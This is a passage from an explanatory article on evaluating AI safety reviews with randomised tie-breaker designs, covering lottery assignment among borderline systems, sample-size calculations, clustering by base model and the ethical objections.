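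The effect of AI safety reviews could differ from the 9% reduction in workplace injuries. A review could prevent more harm than a factory inspection because a repair to an AI model can reach every copy at once, or less if reviewers miss most of the serious faults. Still, the workplace results are a reason not to assume that reviews halve the risk, as they do in the worked example.

### A lottery among borderline systems

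Developers could randomise some of their reviews without leaving their most worrying systems to chance, using what statisticians call a *tie-breaker design*. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) traces the design to a 1969 paper and describes its usual form, in which the top-ranked subjects always receive the treatment, the lowest-ranked never do, and a lottery decides for those in between.

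1. *Rank the systems and record the reasons.* Before anyone orders a review, staff note how worrying each system is and why. If they order a review outside the lottery, they record the reason for that too.
2. *Review the most worrying systems.* These never enter the lottery, and neither does any system that the law requires the developer to review.
3. *Draw lots among the borderline systems.* The developer keeps a record of every draw, including those for systems whose launch it later cancels.
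4. *Measure incidents alike in both groups.* Every borderline system gets the same logs, alerts and reporting rules. The people who classify incidents should not know which systems had a review.
5. *Compare the groups as the lottery assigned them.* Some winners will miss their review and some losers will get one after a new warning. Moving those systems to the other group would bring back the selection bias.

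The 400 reviews in the worked example could follow this plan. Suppose the developers rank systems by hazard and by other factors, such as the number of users, so the ranking does not follow hazard exactly.

| | Always reviewed | Lottery: reviewed | Lottery: not reviewed | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| High-hazard systems among them | 200 | 75 | 75 | 50 |
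| Expected incidents | 20 (10%) | 10 (5%) | 20 (10%) | 24 (6%) |

Comparing the two lottery groups gives the correct risk ratio of 0.5 without the analyst needing to know any system's hazard level. The estimated effect of −5.0 percentage points applies to borderline systems. It is the relevant figure for deciding whether to pay for a few more or a few fewer reviews, but it is not a reliable estimate for the 200 most worrying systems, where a review lowers the risk by 10 points.

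The developer also has to decide how many systems to include in the lottery. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018) analyses this choice with a model in which the outcome follows one straight line for treated subjects and another for untreated ones. Suppose the developer reviews half of its systems and draws lots for a share $\Delta$ in the middle of the ranking. Compared with a lottery for every system, the number of systems needed for the same precision is larger by a factor of

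$$\frac{1}{1-\tfrac34(1-\Delta^2)^2}.$$

| Share of systems in the lottery | Systems needed, compared with a full lottery |
|---|---|
| None (a strict cutoff) | 4.0 times |
| 25% | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times |
| 75% | 1.2 times |
| All | 1.0 times |

A lottery for half the systems thus removes most of the disadvantage of a strict cutoff. These figures use data from the whole ranking and assume that straight lines fit the data. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) studies a method that allows curves. The safest choice is to compare only the borderline systems, as in the example, although this leaves a smaller sample.

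### How many systems a trial needs

If $p_0$ is the risk without a review and $p_1$ the risk with one, the number of systems needed in each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\}}{(p_0-p_1)^2}.$$

The two numbers in the first bracket correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a review that halves the risk, the formula gives these sizes:

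| Yearly risk without a review | Yearly risk with a review | Systems per group | Expected incidents in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | about 430 | 65 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 | 70 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 | 71 |

The precision of the comparison depends largely on the number of incidents in the trial. When incidents are rarer, the trial still needs about as many of them for the same precision, so it must include more systems.

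The lottery in the worked example has only 200 systems in each group, so it would have about a 50% chance of detecting the effect. The developers would need a little over two years of new systems to reach 430 per group.

Detecting a smaller effect would require a much larger trial. If reviews reduced the risk by 9%, from 10% to 9.1%, as inspections did for serious workplace injuries in relative terms, each group would need about 16,700 systems. Johnson and colleagues could detect such a small reduction partly because the workplaces they studied averaged more than four serious injuries a year, which gave them far more events to count.

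An AI trial could also count more common events, such as wrong refunds or minor data leaks, and would then need fewer systems. But a review might prevent minor incidents without preventing severe ones.

Systems that share a base model tend to fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated systems. If each group consisted of families of ten systems, with a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes within a family, the 430 would rise by 45% to about 620. The developer should randomise whole families if a repair to one system would also affect others in its family.

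### Products and deployments, not frontier models

A trial of this kind suits ordinary AI products, agents and individual deployments because there are many of them. Suppose a company supplies a customer-service agent to 5,000 businesses, each of which gives it different instructions, data and permissions. The company's safety team might have time to review 500 of these deployments in detail. It could review the 100 most worrying and choose the other 400 at random from 800 borderline ones. This would measure the effect of reviewing a deployment, but not the effect of reviewing the model that all the businesses share.

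There are too few frontier models for such a trial. If developers released ten a year, each with a 10% risk of an incident, it would take 86 years to collect the 430 models needed per group. Even with enough models, leaving one unreviewed for an experiment would be hard to justify, because a single failure could cause very serious harm. The leading developers already test these models, sometimes because the law requires it. Developers could still randomise smaller decisions, such as which of two qualified teams carries out an optional extra test.

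### The ethical objection

A developer that chooses systems to review at random knowingly leaves some unreviewed, and this may harm people who usually have not agreed to take part in an experiment. The Gujarat results strengthen this objection, because they suggest that experts who choose where to look can achieve much more than random selection.

Defenders of a review lottery usually argue that reviewers cannot examine every system, so some will go unreviewed anyway. The lottery covers only systems that staff consider about equally worrying, and the most dangerous ones still get a review. If a new warning appears about a system that was not selected, the developer should review it at once. OSHA's offices used a lottery because they could not inspect every workplace on their lists.

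In the worked example, the 1,000 systems had 72 incidents under the developers' original choices. They would have 74 with the lottery for borderline systems and about 83 with a lottery for all 1,000. With the borderline lottery, the developers would accept about two extra incidents a year in return for a reliable estimate of whether their reviews work. If the estimate led them to improve or extend the reviews, they could prevent many more than two.

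This reply is much weaker if the developer could review every system but prefers not to. It could review all the borderline systems and use the lottery only to decide the order. The systems still waiting would serve as the comparison group, and the trial would end when the last of them was reviewed. If the wait were short, the analyst would have fewer incidents to compare, so the developer would need more systems to get an equally precise estimate.
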